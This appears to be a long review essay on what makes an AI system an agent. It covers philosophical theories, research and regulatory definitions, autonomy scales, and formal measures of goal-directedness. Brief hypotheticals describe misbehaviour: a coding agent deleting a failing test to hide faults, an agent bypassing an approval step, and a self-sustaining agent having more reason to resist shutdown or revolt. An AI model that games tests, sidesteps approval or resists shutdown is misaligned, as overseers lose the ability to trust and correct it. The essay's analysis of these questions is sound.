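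They conclude that language models have intelligence without agency, which reverses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's description of AI as agency without intelligence. They concede that if "autonomous agent" only means an automatic system that is good at long sequences of tasks, language models with the right extensions may already deserve the name. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, again traces agency back to the way the first cells maintained themselves. In May 2026 he defended the same three conditions at a symposium held by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. According to Facal's (2026) report on the event, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, he said that living things meet the conditions in ways that current AI systems don't.

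Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same conditions. He argued that every AI system is distinguishable from its environment by its hardware or software, uses computing resources to affect that environment, and pursues a goal such as reducing its errors. All AI systems would then be minimal agents, and the concept would be too broad to be useful. But this reading omits the requirement that makes the conditions hard to meet. The boundary and the norms have to come from the system's own activity, and Barandiaran and his co-authors meant this to exclude programmed goals.

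A cell therefore meets the definition of minimal agency easily, but it is very hard for a machine to meet it. Barandiaran and colleagues think that a self-sustaining network of habits, for instance, could also qualify, and they deny the natural suspicion that the definition is really one of life.

A machine might also qualify. Suppose a coding agent took paid jobs, used the money to rent the servers it ran on, and stopped running when it couldn't pay. Its work would help sustain the computation that made the work possible. Losing customers would then be bad for it, somewhat as running out of sugar is bad for a bacterium. Such a system would come much closer to minimal agency than the one that moves the engineer's database. It would also have more reason to resist a shutdown. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly suggest that current models' lack of agency might be a safety feature, because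 a system that can create its own norms can follow human commands but can also revolt.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett kept the words "belief" and "desire" but made them much easier to apply. Suppose you are playing against a chess engine and want to predict its next move. You could study its circuits, or you could read its program and work out what it will do. Both would take far too long. Alternatively, you could adopt what Dennett called the intentional stance:

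1. Assume that the engine is rational.
2. Work out what it should believe, given what it has access to. Here that means the position and the rules.
3. Work out what it should want, given what it is for. Here that means winning.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

If you have just left your queen undefended, you can predict within a second that the engine will take it.

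The philosopher Leonard Dung builds on this idea in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. According to him, a system has a goal in the minimal sense if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. Nothing deeper has to be going on inside the system. A pocket calculator has no goals in this sense, because saying that it wants to get the sum right doesn't help anyone predict its answer. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" gives correct predictions, but "it turns the heater on below 20 degrees" gives them just as simply.

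The coding agent is a much better candidate. Nobody can predict its commands by calculating what its billions of parameters will do. But an engineer who knows that it is moving data between two databases that store dates differently can be fairly sure it will convert the dates, even if she doesn't know which command it will use.

This makes agency depend partly on whether attributing goals is useful for prediction, which varies with who is predicting. A being that could calculate every electrical event in a computer wouldn't need to credit a chess engine with goals, and if it could do the same for brains, it wouldn't need to credit people with them either. Dung still thinks, as Dennett did, that the stance picks out real patterns in behaviour, since the engine would take the undefended queen whether or not anybody was trying to predict it.

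The intentional stance is less helpful with an unfamiliar system. We know what a chess engine is for, so we know which desire to attribute to it. With a new kind of AI system, the goals may be what we want to find out. Knowing what its developers trained it to do isn't enough, because it may have learned to pursue something else. Knowing its past behaviour isn't enough either, because many different goals will fit the same behaviour.

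Suppose the coding agent deletes a test that keeps failing. It may be trying to build a working database and have wrongly judged that the test was out of date. Or it may be trying to make the list of failures disappear. Both explanations fit the log, but they give different predictions about what the agent will do the next time it can hide a fault. The assumption of rationality makes it harder to tell which is right, because any system that isn't perfectly rational will sometimes act against its own goals, so we can explain away almost any evidence as a mistake.

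Dung says that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. If that is also true of the model inside the coding agent, the model is only continuing the log, and we should expect different mistakes from it than if its goal were a working database.

Dennett's approach can still help here, because people can change the circumstances and see which attribution keeps predicting the system's behavior. Researchers have built formal measures of goal-directedness on this idea. But someone has to propose the goals to compare, and if the right one isn't among them, the best of the others may seem to fit until the situation changes.

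### Agency in degrees

Agency can be a matter of degree under both minimal agency and the intentional stance, though both seem to require a yes or a no. At the IVADO symposium, Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, used nearly the same three conditions as Barandiaran but let each come in degrees. She concluded that systems trained by reinforcement learning have limited agency, because they learn by interacting with their environment, but their designers specify the goal and fix the boundary between system and environment.

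Dung develops the idea of degrees in more detail by scoring systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. The table shows what each involves and roughly where the chatbot and the coding agent would fall. Dung wrote mainly about models without scaffolds, so the last column applies his criteria to a case he doesn't discuss.

| Dimension | What raises the score | Chatbot | Coding agent |
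|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or maintaining some state in many different situations | Minimal | Clear for the length of the job |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Little or none | Needs a request, then runs alone |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person in between | None | High within the company's software |
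| Planning | Having learned that some outcomes are useful for getting others later | Slight | Considerable |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them | Disputed | Disputed |

Some dimensions of agency are demanding at the upper end. A highly goal-directed system represents how good an outcome would be and how its actions would lead there, whereas a habitual system has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists distinguish the two in animals by making a reward unappealing. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make it dislike the food. If the rat presses less even before it has tasted food from the lever again, it was pressing to get the food, but if it keeps pressing, it was acting from habit.

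An engineer could do the same with the coding agent by adding a note at noon that the company is about to scrap the billing system. If the agent stops converting the billing code though no one told it to stop, it was doing that work for the sake of the result.

On this account, no single dimension other than goal-directedness is essential. A person with locked-in syndrome who can move only her eyes scores very low on efficacy but is obviously an agent.

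Chai and Railton list seven capacities instead. An agent can represent its surroundings, its own state and its options. It has goals or values and directs its resources towards them. It forms expectations about how good the results of each option would be, and chooses on that basis. It plans and monitors itself over time, and it learns when results differ from what it expected. The seventh capacity, autonomy, is the ability to exercise the other six without outside control.

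A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this, because it only responds to a stimulus in a fixed way. A sponge larva can't plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place on a reef to settle. Chai and Railton therefore count it, like the robotic vacuum cleaner, as a modest agent. They treat coding agents as a clear and commercially mature example of AI agency. The overnight agent is good at planning and choosing but weak at learning, since the model itself doesn't change overnight.

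At the symposium, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed three levels of agency. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. It is much easier to achieve than Barandiaran's version, which requires a system to maintain itself. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons.

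The coding agent has minimal agency on Sebo's account. Whether it also has intentional agency depends on whether language models have beliefs and desires, which are central to the standard theory of action. The agent is hard to place in a scheme where each level builds on the one below. It can write a competent criticism of its own plan and then change the plan, which looks like part of rational agency, but it is doubtful whether it has any desires. A profile with separate dimensions can record this unevenness more easily than a series of levels can.

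But a system's profile depends heavily on which dimensions are included. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* uses eight, including embodiment and how much a system's parts work together. Including embodiment lowers the scores of nearly all current AI systems compared with animals, and we can't determine by experiment whether it should be included.

Crook's own use of profiles suggests a better way to choose. He discusses a video recommender that learns to maximise the time people spend watching. It has no body and acts only when somebody opens the app, so people don't recognise it as an agent. But it pursues its objective flexibly and effectively, which makes it hard to deal with. Someone who would know to be careful around a growling dog may stay up later than she meant to, watching videos, without noticing that anything is working against her. Crook's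 dimensions help because they separate the features by which people recognise an agent from the features that make it hard to deal with. The coding agent has a similar profile, but it is called an agent, which gives people a warning they don't get with the recommender.

### Goals that somebody else assigned

Many people feel that AI systems can't really be agents because their goals aren't their own. At the IVADO symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, said that agency in the philosophical sense involves interacting with one's surroundings, adapting to them, and pursuing one's own ends. AI agents interact and adapt, but people assign their goals. Marion Korosec-Serfaty made a related point with Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have a source of purpose within them, and artefacts, which get their purposes from whoever makes or uses them.

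Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, who are also products of biology and upbringing. If an outside origin were enough to disqualify a goal, hardly any human goals would count. Nobody chooses to enjoy sugar, for example. A woman who became a doctor because her parents insisted may still want very much to be a good one, and it would be absurd to say that only her parents are acting as agents when she treats a patient.

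This reply seems right about where goals come from, but the doctor and the coding agent may differ in other ways. The doctor can come to doubt that medicine is worthwhile and give it up. Chai and Railton observe that agents in nature are more flexible because they can change their final goals as well as the smaller goals that serve them. Current AI systems, including the coding agent, mostly have freedom only over the smaller goals. Chai and Railton describe this limit as the current situation and don't think it is part of the idea of an AI agent.

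If bacteria are agents, agency in general can't require the ability to reconsider final goals. A bacterium's attraction to sugar comes from evolution, and the bacterium will never question it. Barandiaran would say that the goal is still the bacterium's own because it will die if it fails. Barandiaran and colleagues even allow norms to come from society, as long as the individual internalises them and is affected by succeeding or failing. So on their account too, the coding agent's goal can come from outside. The agent is disqualified because it will be no worse off if the move to the new database goes wrong, although the engineer will be.

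Developers adjusted the model's parameters after bad results in training, so someone could object that failure did affect it. But those adjustments made the model fit the developers' standard better. Doing badly in training did not bring it closer to breaking down, just as being out of tune does not bring a piano closer to breaking down.

Anandi Hattiangadi, who also spoke at the symposium, would reject the whole comparison. In her view, language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so they have no goals, whether their own or somebody else's. She thinks the more immediate danger is that people will treat these systems as agents and trust them too much. Cossette-Lefebvre also worried that calling them agents can confuse people about who is responsible. This concern doesn't depend on his view of agency. Even if the coding agent has goals of its own, the engineer still chose the job,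 gave the agent access to the database and went home.

### What a graded account gives up

If agency comes in degrees along several dimensions, "Is it an agent?" no longer has an informative answer. Two people could agree on every score in the coding agent's profile and still disagree about whether to call it an agent, and the profile wouldn't show that either was wrong.

Dung still requires an agent to have at least minimal goal-directedness, whatever else it can do. A robot that chose its movements at random might act independently, starting up by itself and knocking over a vase, but it wouldn't be an agent because it would have no goal. The requirement also excludes tables and calculators. But every bacterium and every chess engine meets it, so we learn very little about a system from knowing that it does too.

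Often, two systems can't even be ranked by how much agency they have. On Dung's account, one system has more agency overall only if it scores at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on at least one. The coding agent has more agency than the chatbot by this test. But the coding agent and a cat can't be ranked, because the cat starts its own activities and acquires new preferences over its life, while the coding agent probably plans better.

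Such ties could be very common. Suppose every agent has either minimal or high goal-directedness and scores zero, minimal or high on each of the other four dimensions. There are then 2 × 3⁴ = 162 possible profiles. If you picked two different profiles at random, there would be about a 71 per cent chance that neither ranked above the other. Real systems would be somewhat easier to rank, because some of these abilities tend to go together. To rank all of them, someone would still have to decide how much planning is worth a given amount of autonomy, because the concept of agency doesn't determine this.

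Sebo and Dominic Martin, an ethicist who spoke at the same event, both recommend starting from the practical or moral question and asking which capacities bear on it. Someone who wants to know whether we could wrong a system by switching it off would look for beliefs and desires. An engineer deciding whether she can safely give a system unsupervised access to the company's database would find its scores on efficacy and autonomy more useful, and she doesn't need to know whether it can reflect on its reasons.

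## How do AI researchers and regulators define an agent?

Computer scientists mostly define an agent by what it does and leave aside whether it has real beliefs or desires. Some early definitions are so broad that a thermostat satisfies them. Since language models began to use tools, researchers have preferred to score systems on several scales, while companies have written definitions that suit their own products. Regulators now describe agents too, mostly in guidance rather than law.

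### Definitions from before language models

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines an agent very broadly, as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as a motor or a screen. Thermostats, chess engines and coding agents all qualify, as does a pocket calculator, which senses key presses and displays digits.

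Russell and Norvig define a rational agent more narrowly, as one that should choose the action it can expect to do best by some performance measure, given everything it has perceived and the knowledge its designer built in (quoted in Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*). Russell and Norvig add that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own experience. A thermostat has no autonomy in this sense, even if it runs for ten years without anyone touching it.

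Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings set a higher standard in 1995, and Botti lists the four properties it requires. Autonomy means the system decides what to do without direct human intervention. Reactivity means it notices changes and responds in time. A pro-active system also takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. Social ability means it can deal with other agents or with people. The thermostat has the first two properties at most. The chatbot is good at conversation but does nothing until somebody writes to it. The coding agent plausibly has all four, although the people it could talk to are asleep while it works.

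In 1996 Stan Franklin and Art Graesser tried to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. A program that reads timesheets and prints payslips fails this test because the payslips don't change the next month's timesheets. A thermostat does affect what it senses later, since it warms the room it measures, but it is doubtful whether it has an agenda. Wooldridge wrote in 1999 that agents act to meet their "design objectives", which doesn't require them to have an agenda of their own. A coding agent clearly meets Wooldridge's condition, but it meets Franklin and Graesser's only if a goal typed in by an engineer can become the agent's own.

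Other researchers built belief-desire-intention programs, which take their structure from Bratman's planning theory in the philosophy of action. The beliefs are stored information about the environment, the desires are outcomes the program could try to bring about, and the intentions are the outcomes it has committed to. On each cycle, the program updates its beliefs, drops intentions it has fulfilled or can't fulfil, and takes the next step in a plan for the rest. A delivery robot built this way doesn't reconsider its destination at every corner, but it looks for another route if the lift is broken. The robot has intentions in the programmer's sense because the programmer labelled part of its memory "intentions".

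In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and everything else is its environment. The environment provides a reward after each action. The agent is supposed to learn a policy π that makes

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

as large as possible. Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, γ is the discount factor, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The formula is exact about the goal, but "agent" is only the name of a role in the problem. A policy that picks its actions at random is still an agent, just a bad one.

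Whoever sets up the problem also decides where the agent ends and its environment begins. A notes file is part of the environment if the agent is the language model alone, but it is the agent's memory if the agent includes the scaffold. The coding agent receives no rewards during the night. Its developers provided rewards in training, and the engineer is running the resulting policy.

### Scales instead of a single test

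*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes agentic systems as ones that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. A longer version of the definition adds that the system's actions contribute consistently to its goals over an extended period, and that nobody has specified its behaviour in advance. This excludes the thermostat, but "complex", "limited" and "extended" don't mark a clear boundary, and the paper describes only degrees of "agenticness".

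Chan and colleagues also avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency:

- underspecification, or how well the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as though its designers built it to achieve a particular measurable objective
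- long-term planning, which covers decisions that depend on one another and predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) puts image classifiers near the bottom of a similar scale and a language model that can book a holiday near the top.

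Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do, though they insist that people remain responsible for the harm those systems cause. They say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but lack agency because they affect only the product they are making. This fits awkwardly with an account in which agency comes in degrees. A welding robot affects the world directly and serves a definite objective, so by the paper's criteria it should have a little agency. It scores low mainly on underspecification, since somebody programmed each movement.

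*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, characterizes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Under their definition, a system that has no goal or can't affect its environment isn't an agent. They grade efficacy from 0 to 5 by combining how much the system can change with the kind of environment it works in. The environment can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", which means that the system affects the outside world only through people. The coding agent is hard to place because the company's database is neither a simulation nor a material object, and the agent acts on the data directly. An agent that trades shares is also hard to place, though it could do much more damage than a robotic vacuum cleaner, whose environment is physical.

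Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have focused more on how a system chooses its goals and plans. One list from AI safety research has six traits, each a matter of degree. The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world (self-awareness). It considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones (planning), and chooses among them by the value of their results (consequentialism). It takes account of distant and long-term effects (scale). Its parts all work towards the same plan (coherence), and it changes the plan when circumstances change (flexibility).

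The coding agent does well on planning and flexibility but probably badly on scale, because its job gives it no reason to look beyond the new database. None of the six traits concerns human supervision. A system that asked a person's permission before every action could still have all six, and it might plan carefully around that person.

Researchers can also agree on criteria and disagree about which systems meet them. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) require an agent to have interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity, drawing partly on Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency. They conclude that systems based on large models meet these conditions more fully than any earlier kind of AI, whereas Barandiaran thinks such systems have no agency. The two sides disagree mostly because Wissuchek and Zschech count any goal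 that guides the system as normativity, even one the engineer supplied.

### Who chooses the next step

Engineers often care less about goals than about which part of the software controls what happens. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which the developer's code determines the sequence of steps, from agents, in which the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, praises this definition. His main complaint about the word "agent" is that people use it as if everyone shared their definition.

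The engineer could have used a workflow to move her database. Her code would list the tables, have the model convert each one, run the tests, and email her if any failed. The model might do most of the difficult work, but unlike the coding agent, it couldn't decide to run the tests early or abandon the whole approach partway through. Anthropic calls both workflows and agents "agentic systems", so a company can truthfully describe a product as agentic even if the model never chooses a step.

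Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, report the definition used at a global bank. Agentic AI there means systems that achieve goals for somebody by autonomously working out and executing a series of actions that "invoke other systems and change their state". They write the process as three lines:

a_t = π(o_t, m_t; θ)

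m_{t+1} = μ(m_t, o_t, a_t)

s_{t+1} ~ T(· | s_t, a_t)

In the first line, a model with parameters θ chooses the action a_t from its latest observation, o_t, and its memory, m_t. The second line updates the memory. The third gives the probability of each possible next state of the environment, s_{t+1}, after that action. For the coding agent, o_t might be an error message, m_t its notes and the record of the run, and a_t a command that rewrites a table. The chatbot also produces an output at each step, but its text alone doesn't change any records.

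The bank has good reason to care about changes of state, because an error in one record can spread to later decisions. But the condition arguably excludes a system that reads hundreds of papers over several hours and writes a report, since it does not change the systems it consults. Chan and colleagues use a similar task to illustrate increasing agency.

The table compares the criteria. Where a definition is graded, "yes" means that the feature raises a system's score.

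| Definition | Acts on its surroundings | Has a goal | Free of step-by-step direction | Extends over time | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | No | No | No | Perception |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reactivity, social ability |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Yes, its own | Yes | Yes | Affects what it senses later |
| Belief-desire-intention software | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A store of beliefs |
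| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, reward | No | Yes | Learning |
| Shavit and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited supervision |
| Chan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No person in between |
| *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Generality |
| Six traits from AI safety | Implied | Yes | No | Yes | Self-awareness, coherence, flexibility |
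| Anthropic | Yes, with tools | Yes, a task | Yes | No | The model directs the process |
| The bank in Ali and colleagues | Yes, on other systems | Yes | Yes | Several steps | Changes of state |

### Levels of autonomy

Scales of autonomy are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The Society of Automotive Engineers has six levels for cars, from no automation to a car that never needs a driver. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt these levels to AI agents in general.

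Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far the designers mean an agent to work without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. The engineer could give the database job to the same agent at any of them:

1. As an operator, she plans the move and carries it out, and the agent helps when she asks.
2. As a collaborator, she divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
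3. As a consultant, she answers its questions, such as which table names to keep, while it does the planning and the work.
4. As an approver, she hears from it only before steps that she has marked as risky, such as deleting the old database.
5. As an observer, she can read the log, but the agent never asks her anything.

The overnight agent is at level 5, but she could move it to level 4 the next evening without changing the model or its tools. So a statement that a model is a level 5 agent is incomplete without describing how people have set the model up.

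The level names can be confusing. Morris and colleagues name their levels after the AI's role, so their "consultant" is an AI that advises a person. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the person, and the AI is already doing most of the work.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it may be highly autonomous if it processes figures all day without supervision. An agent with dozens of tools that asks before using any of them has more agency but less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses separate five-level scales for the two and counts reversibility under agency. If the coding agent deletes the only copy of a table, the table is equally hard to recover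 whether or not the engineer approved the deletion.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses a single scale on which a system moves up as its user provides less input and its developers write less of the code that controls it. But these two changes don't always go together. A payroll program that runs every month may need no input from anyone and still follow its developers' code exactly.

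People choose how much autonomy an agent has, so an organisation can limit it according to how much responsibility it will accept. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels of permitted autonomy, from "hands on" to "mind off", based on what an agent is authorised to do in use rather than what it is technically able to do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes a pilot in which researchers rated agents by reading their code, where many of the choices about autonomy are visible.

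However, a permitted level only records what people intended. If an agent bypassed an approval step, it would still be at level 4 by design, but the engineer would in practice be an observer. The same would be true if she approved every request without reading it.

### Official definitions and the law

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* introduces a report by its expert group that distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI". AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools to reach specific goals, and adapt to changes. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up complex work and continue for long periods with little supervision. The overnight coding agent falls between the two because it works for a long time without supervision, but alone.

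The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, likewise reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several others. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that one model with tools and a goal is already agentic. Ordinary usage supports them, and the narrower definition could lead a regulator to overlook a single agent with access to all of a company's records.

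Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven laws and frameworks and concluded that, as of the end of March 2026, no widely adopted and binding legal definition of agentic AI existed. The EU's AI Act doesn't mention the term, but it covers agents as "AI systems", which operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The risk framework from the US standards agency NIST uses almost the same words. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office acknowledges that agentic AI has no formal legal definition, but describes it as a combination of language models and other tools that can plan, reason, act and learn.

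Agents are therefore subject to general rules, which may not fit them well. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. Osmond and Jego imagine a company that takes somebody else's language model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The company is the deployer, but it has also created most of what makes the system an agent. Osmond and Jego think the Act doesn't make clear who would be liable for the results.

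They also say regulators make a technical mistake by treating autonomy as a matter of degree. In their view, a system becomes an agent when somebody puts the model in a loop with tools, which is a structural difference. The loop is either there or not, but it can include an approval step after every action or none, and their own proposed definition mentions "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. A regulator could reasonably ask both whether there is a loop and how much human intervention it involves.

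### Old ideas and mislabelled products

Botti also objects to "multiagentic", which he considers a new word for multi-agent systems. His case is strongest where people treat agentic AI as several agents working together, as the OECD does, because researchers were already studying how programs could cooperate, negotiate and decide whom to trust. In 1996 a standards body began issuing protocols for communication between agents from different developers. Companies are now addressing the same problem with new protocols.

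Wooldridge and Jennings's definition fits the overnight coding agent unchanged, which also supports Botti's argument. But an old definition can apply to a new ability. The designer of a belief-desire-intention program usually had to supply plans for the situations the program would face, whereas a language model can propose a plan for a database it has never seen. Botti accepts that recent models are an advance, and he wants their developers to use the earlier research.

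According to Wissuchek and Zschech, recent writers chose "agentic" for systems with some real agency because people had long used "agent" loosely for chatbots and other software that only seemed to act like a person. Sellers soon used "agentic" just as loosely. Buntz (2026), in *In 2026, "agentic" is everywhere. Autonomy is not*, describes how companies at the CES technology fair applied it to a television that recognises who is in the room. TomTom and Amazon had earlier announced an "agentic navigation experience", which Buntz thought resembled a fluent voice assistant more than a system that acts alone. He contrasts such products with the driverless taxi that took him to his hotel.

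The television is an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition because it has a camera or some other sensor and controls a screen. But calling it an agent misleads customers, who expect something closer to the taxi. *Defining AI Agents* describes a study in which people were so unsure how much an agent would do that they hesitated to give it instructions.

Definitions that list components make this kind of labelling easier. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) begins with a system that can autonomously plan and carry out a multi-step task, but also lists features such as outputting a plan, calling tools, and using standard protocols to communicate. A vendor could add all of these to an ordinary program whose code still chose every step. An agent that could work alone all night would lack one of the features if its developers had connected its tools without a standard protocol.

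Expert buyers can have trouble telling the difference too. Ali and colleagues describe a trial in which a bank's panel scored ten "agentic" platforms on nine qualities, including memory, planning and tool use, based only on the vendors' demonstrations and presentations. Scores for eight of the nine qualities correlated with the total at 0.93 or higher. A platform with excellent memory shouldn't automatically be good at following communication standards, so Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a polished demonstration raised every score. Ten platforms is a small sample, though, and some vendors may have been better at everything. Ali and colleagues recommend that buyers ask for records of actual runs, which could show whether the model or the vendor's code chose each step. In their experience, most of the systems companies had deployed were workflows with a few agentic steps.

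## Can goal-directedness be measured?

Most definitions of an agent mention a goal, but a log of a system's actions doesn't contain one. The coding agent's log shows commands and results, and the engineer has to infer what the commands were for, if anything. Since 2018 researchers have proposed several ways to turn that inference into a number. Critics reply that the number depends on choices the measurer makes.

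### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare explaining a system's behaviour as that of a device, which responds to each input according to a rule, with explaining it as that of an agent, which does whatever best serves some goal. A falling stone is easier to explain as a device. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is easier to explain as an agent, because describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

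The observer begins by giving the two explanations equal odds. After watching the system, she works out

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent explanation gave to this behaviour in advance, averaged over the possible goals, and D is the corresponding average over the possible device rules. An explanation that would have fitted almost anything gives little probability to any particular behaviour, so it loses to one that made a definite prediction.

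Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. The agent explanation had four possible goals, one for each balloon. In the device explanation, the triangle followed a table that gave a move for every combination of its last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are about 280 trillion possible tables. Both explanations allowed for some mistakes.

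When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times as probable under the device explanation. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. That path was about 98,000 times as probable under the agent explanation, a higher ratio than for the direct path, because the balloon was so hard to reach by accident.

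The method is less convincing when neither explanation fits. After 100 random moves, the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device. But treating all four moves as equally likely at every step would have predicted the sequence better than either explanation did, so the 92 per cent means only that the device explanation fitted less badly than the other one.

The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then switched to another. If an agent could have only one goal per run, the device explanation won easily. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent explanation won by an even larger margin for the same moves.

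Outside a small maze, the observer also has to decide how much weight to give each possible rule and goal. If she gives shorter descriptions more weight, which seems natural, she could never favour the agent explanation by more than a fixed amount, however long she watched. This is because she can redescribe any agent as a device by writing a planning program of fixed length into the device's rule. If she also penalises rules that take a long time to compute, nearly everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the planning in the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving the agent explanation a handicap to compensate.

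### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a mouse always turns left in a maze and finds cheese there. An experimenter then rearranges the maze so that turning left leads away from the cheese. If the mouse learns of the change and starts turning right, it had been turning left because that led to the cheese.

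A thermostat fails this test. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will still switch the machine on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The coding agent might pass. The engineer could change a command that repairs damaged tables so that it deletes them instead, and update the tool's manual to match. If the agent read the manual and stopped using the command, it would have been choosing the command for its effect.

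Anyone applying the test must decide how much time to allow for adaptation and what counts as adaptation by the system. Suppose the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won. AlphaGo's network would keep playing for more territory, but if its developers retrained it under the new rules, it would learn to play differently. Likewise, the thermostat's manufacturer would have designed a different thermostat for air conditioners. We would need a reason to count retraining, but not redesign, as adaptation by the system.

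MacDermott, Fox and colleagues raise another objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Kenton and colleagues represent a situation as a diagram of causes and effects. Some variables stand for mechanisms, the rules that connect one event to another, but Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. In the simplest mouse case, the location of the cheese could be an ordinary fact that the mouse observes, or it could be part of the rule that determines which move leads to cheese. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the method finds an agent only if the diagram labels the location as part of the rule, although the mouse and the maze are the same either way.

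### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure that comes in degrees and doesn't require anyone to label mechanisms. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. The calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome.
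2. For every level of success at that goal, from the worst possible to the best, find the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it serves the goal.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the score that a uniformly random guess would get.

In symbols,

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ_D ( log π^maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

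π is the system's own policy, and E_π is the average over the situations and choices that this policy produces. The sum covers every decision D. Pa_D is the information available when the system makes the decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The maximum is over all policies π^maxent from step 2.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, smells which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The policies from step 2 all go towards the cheese with probability

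e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β says how reliably the policy serves the goal. At β = 0 this is one half, and as β grows it approaches 1. The policy that best predicts the mouse is the one that also goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, which has β = log 3, or about 1.1. Its average score is

0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 ≈ −0.33

A random guess scores log ½, or about −0.69. The difference is about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The table gives the score for other mice.

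| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
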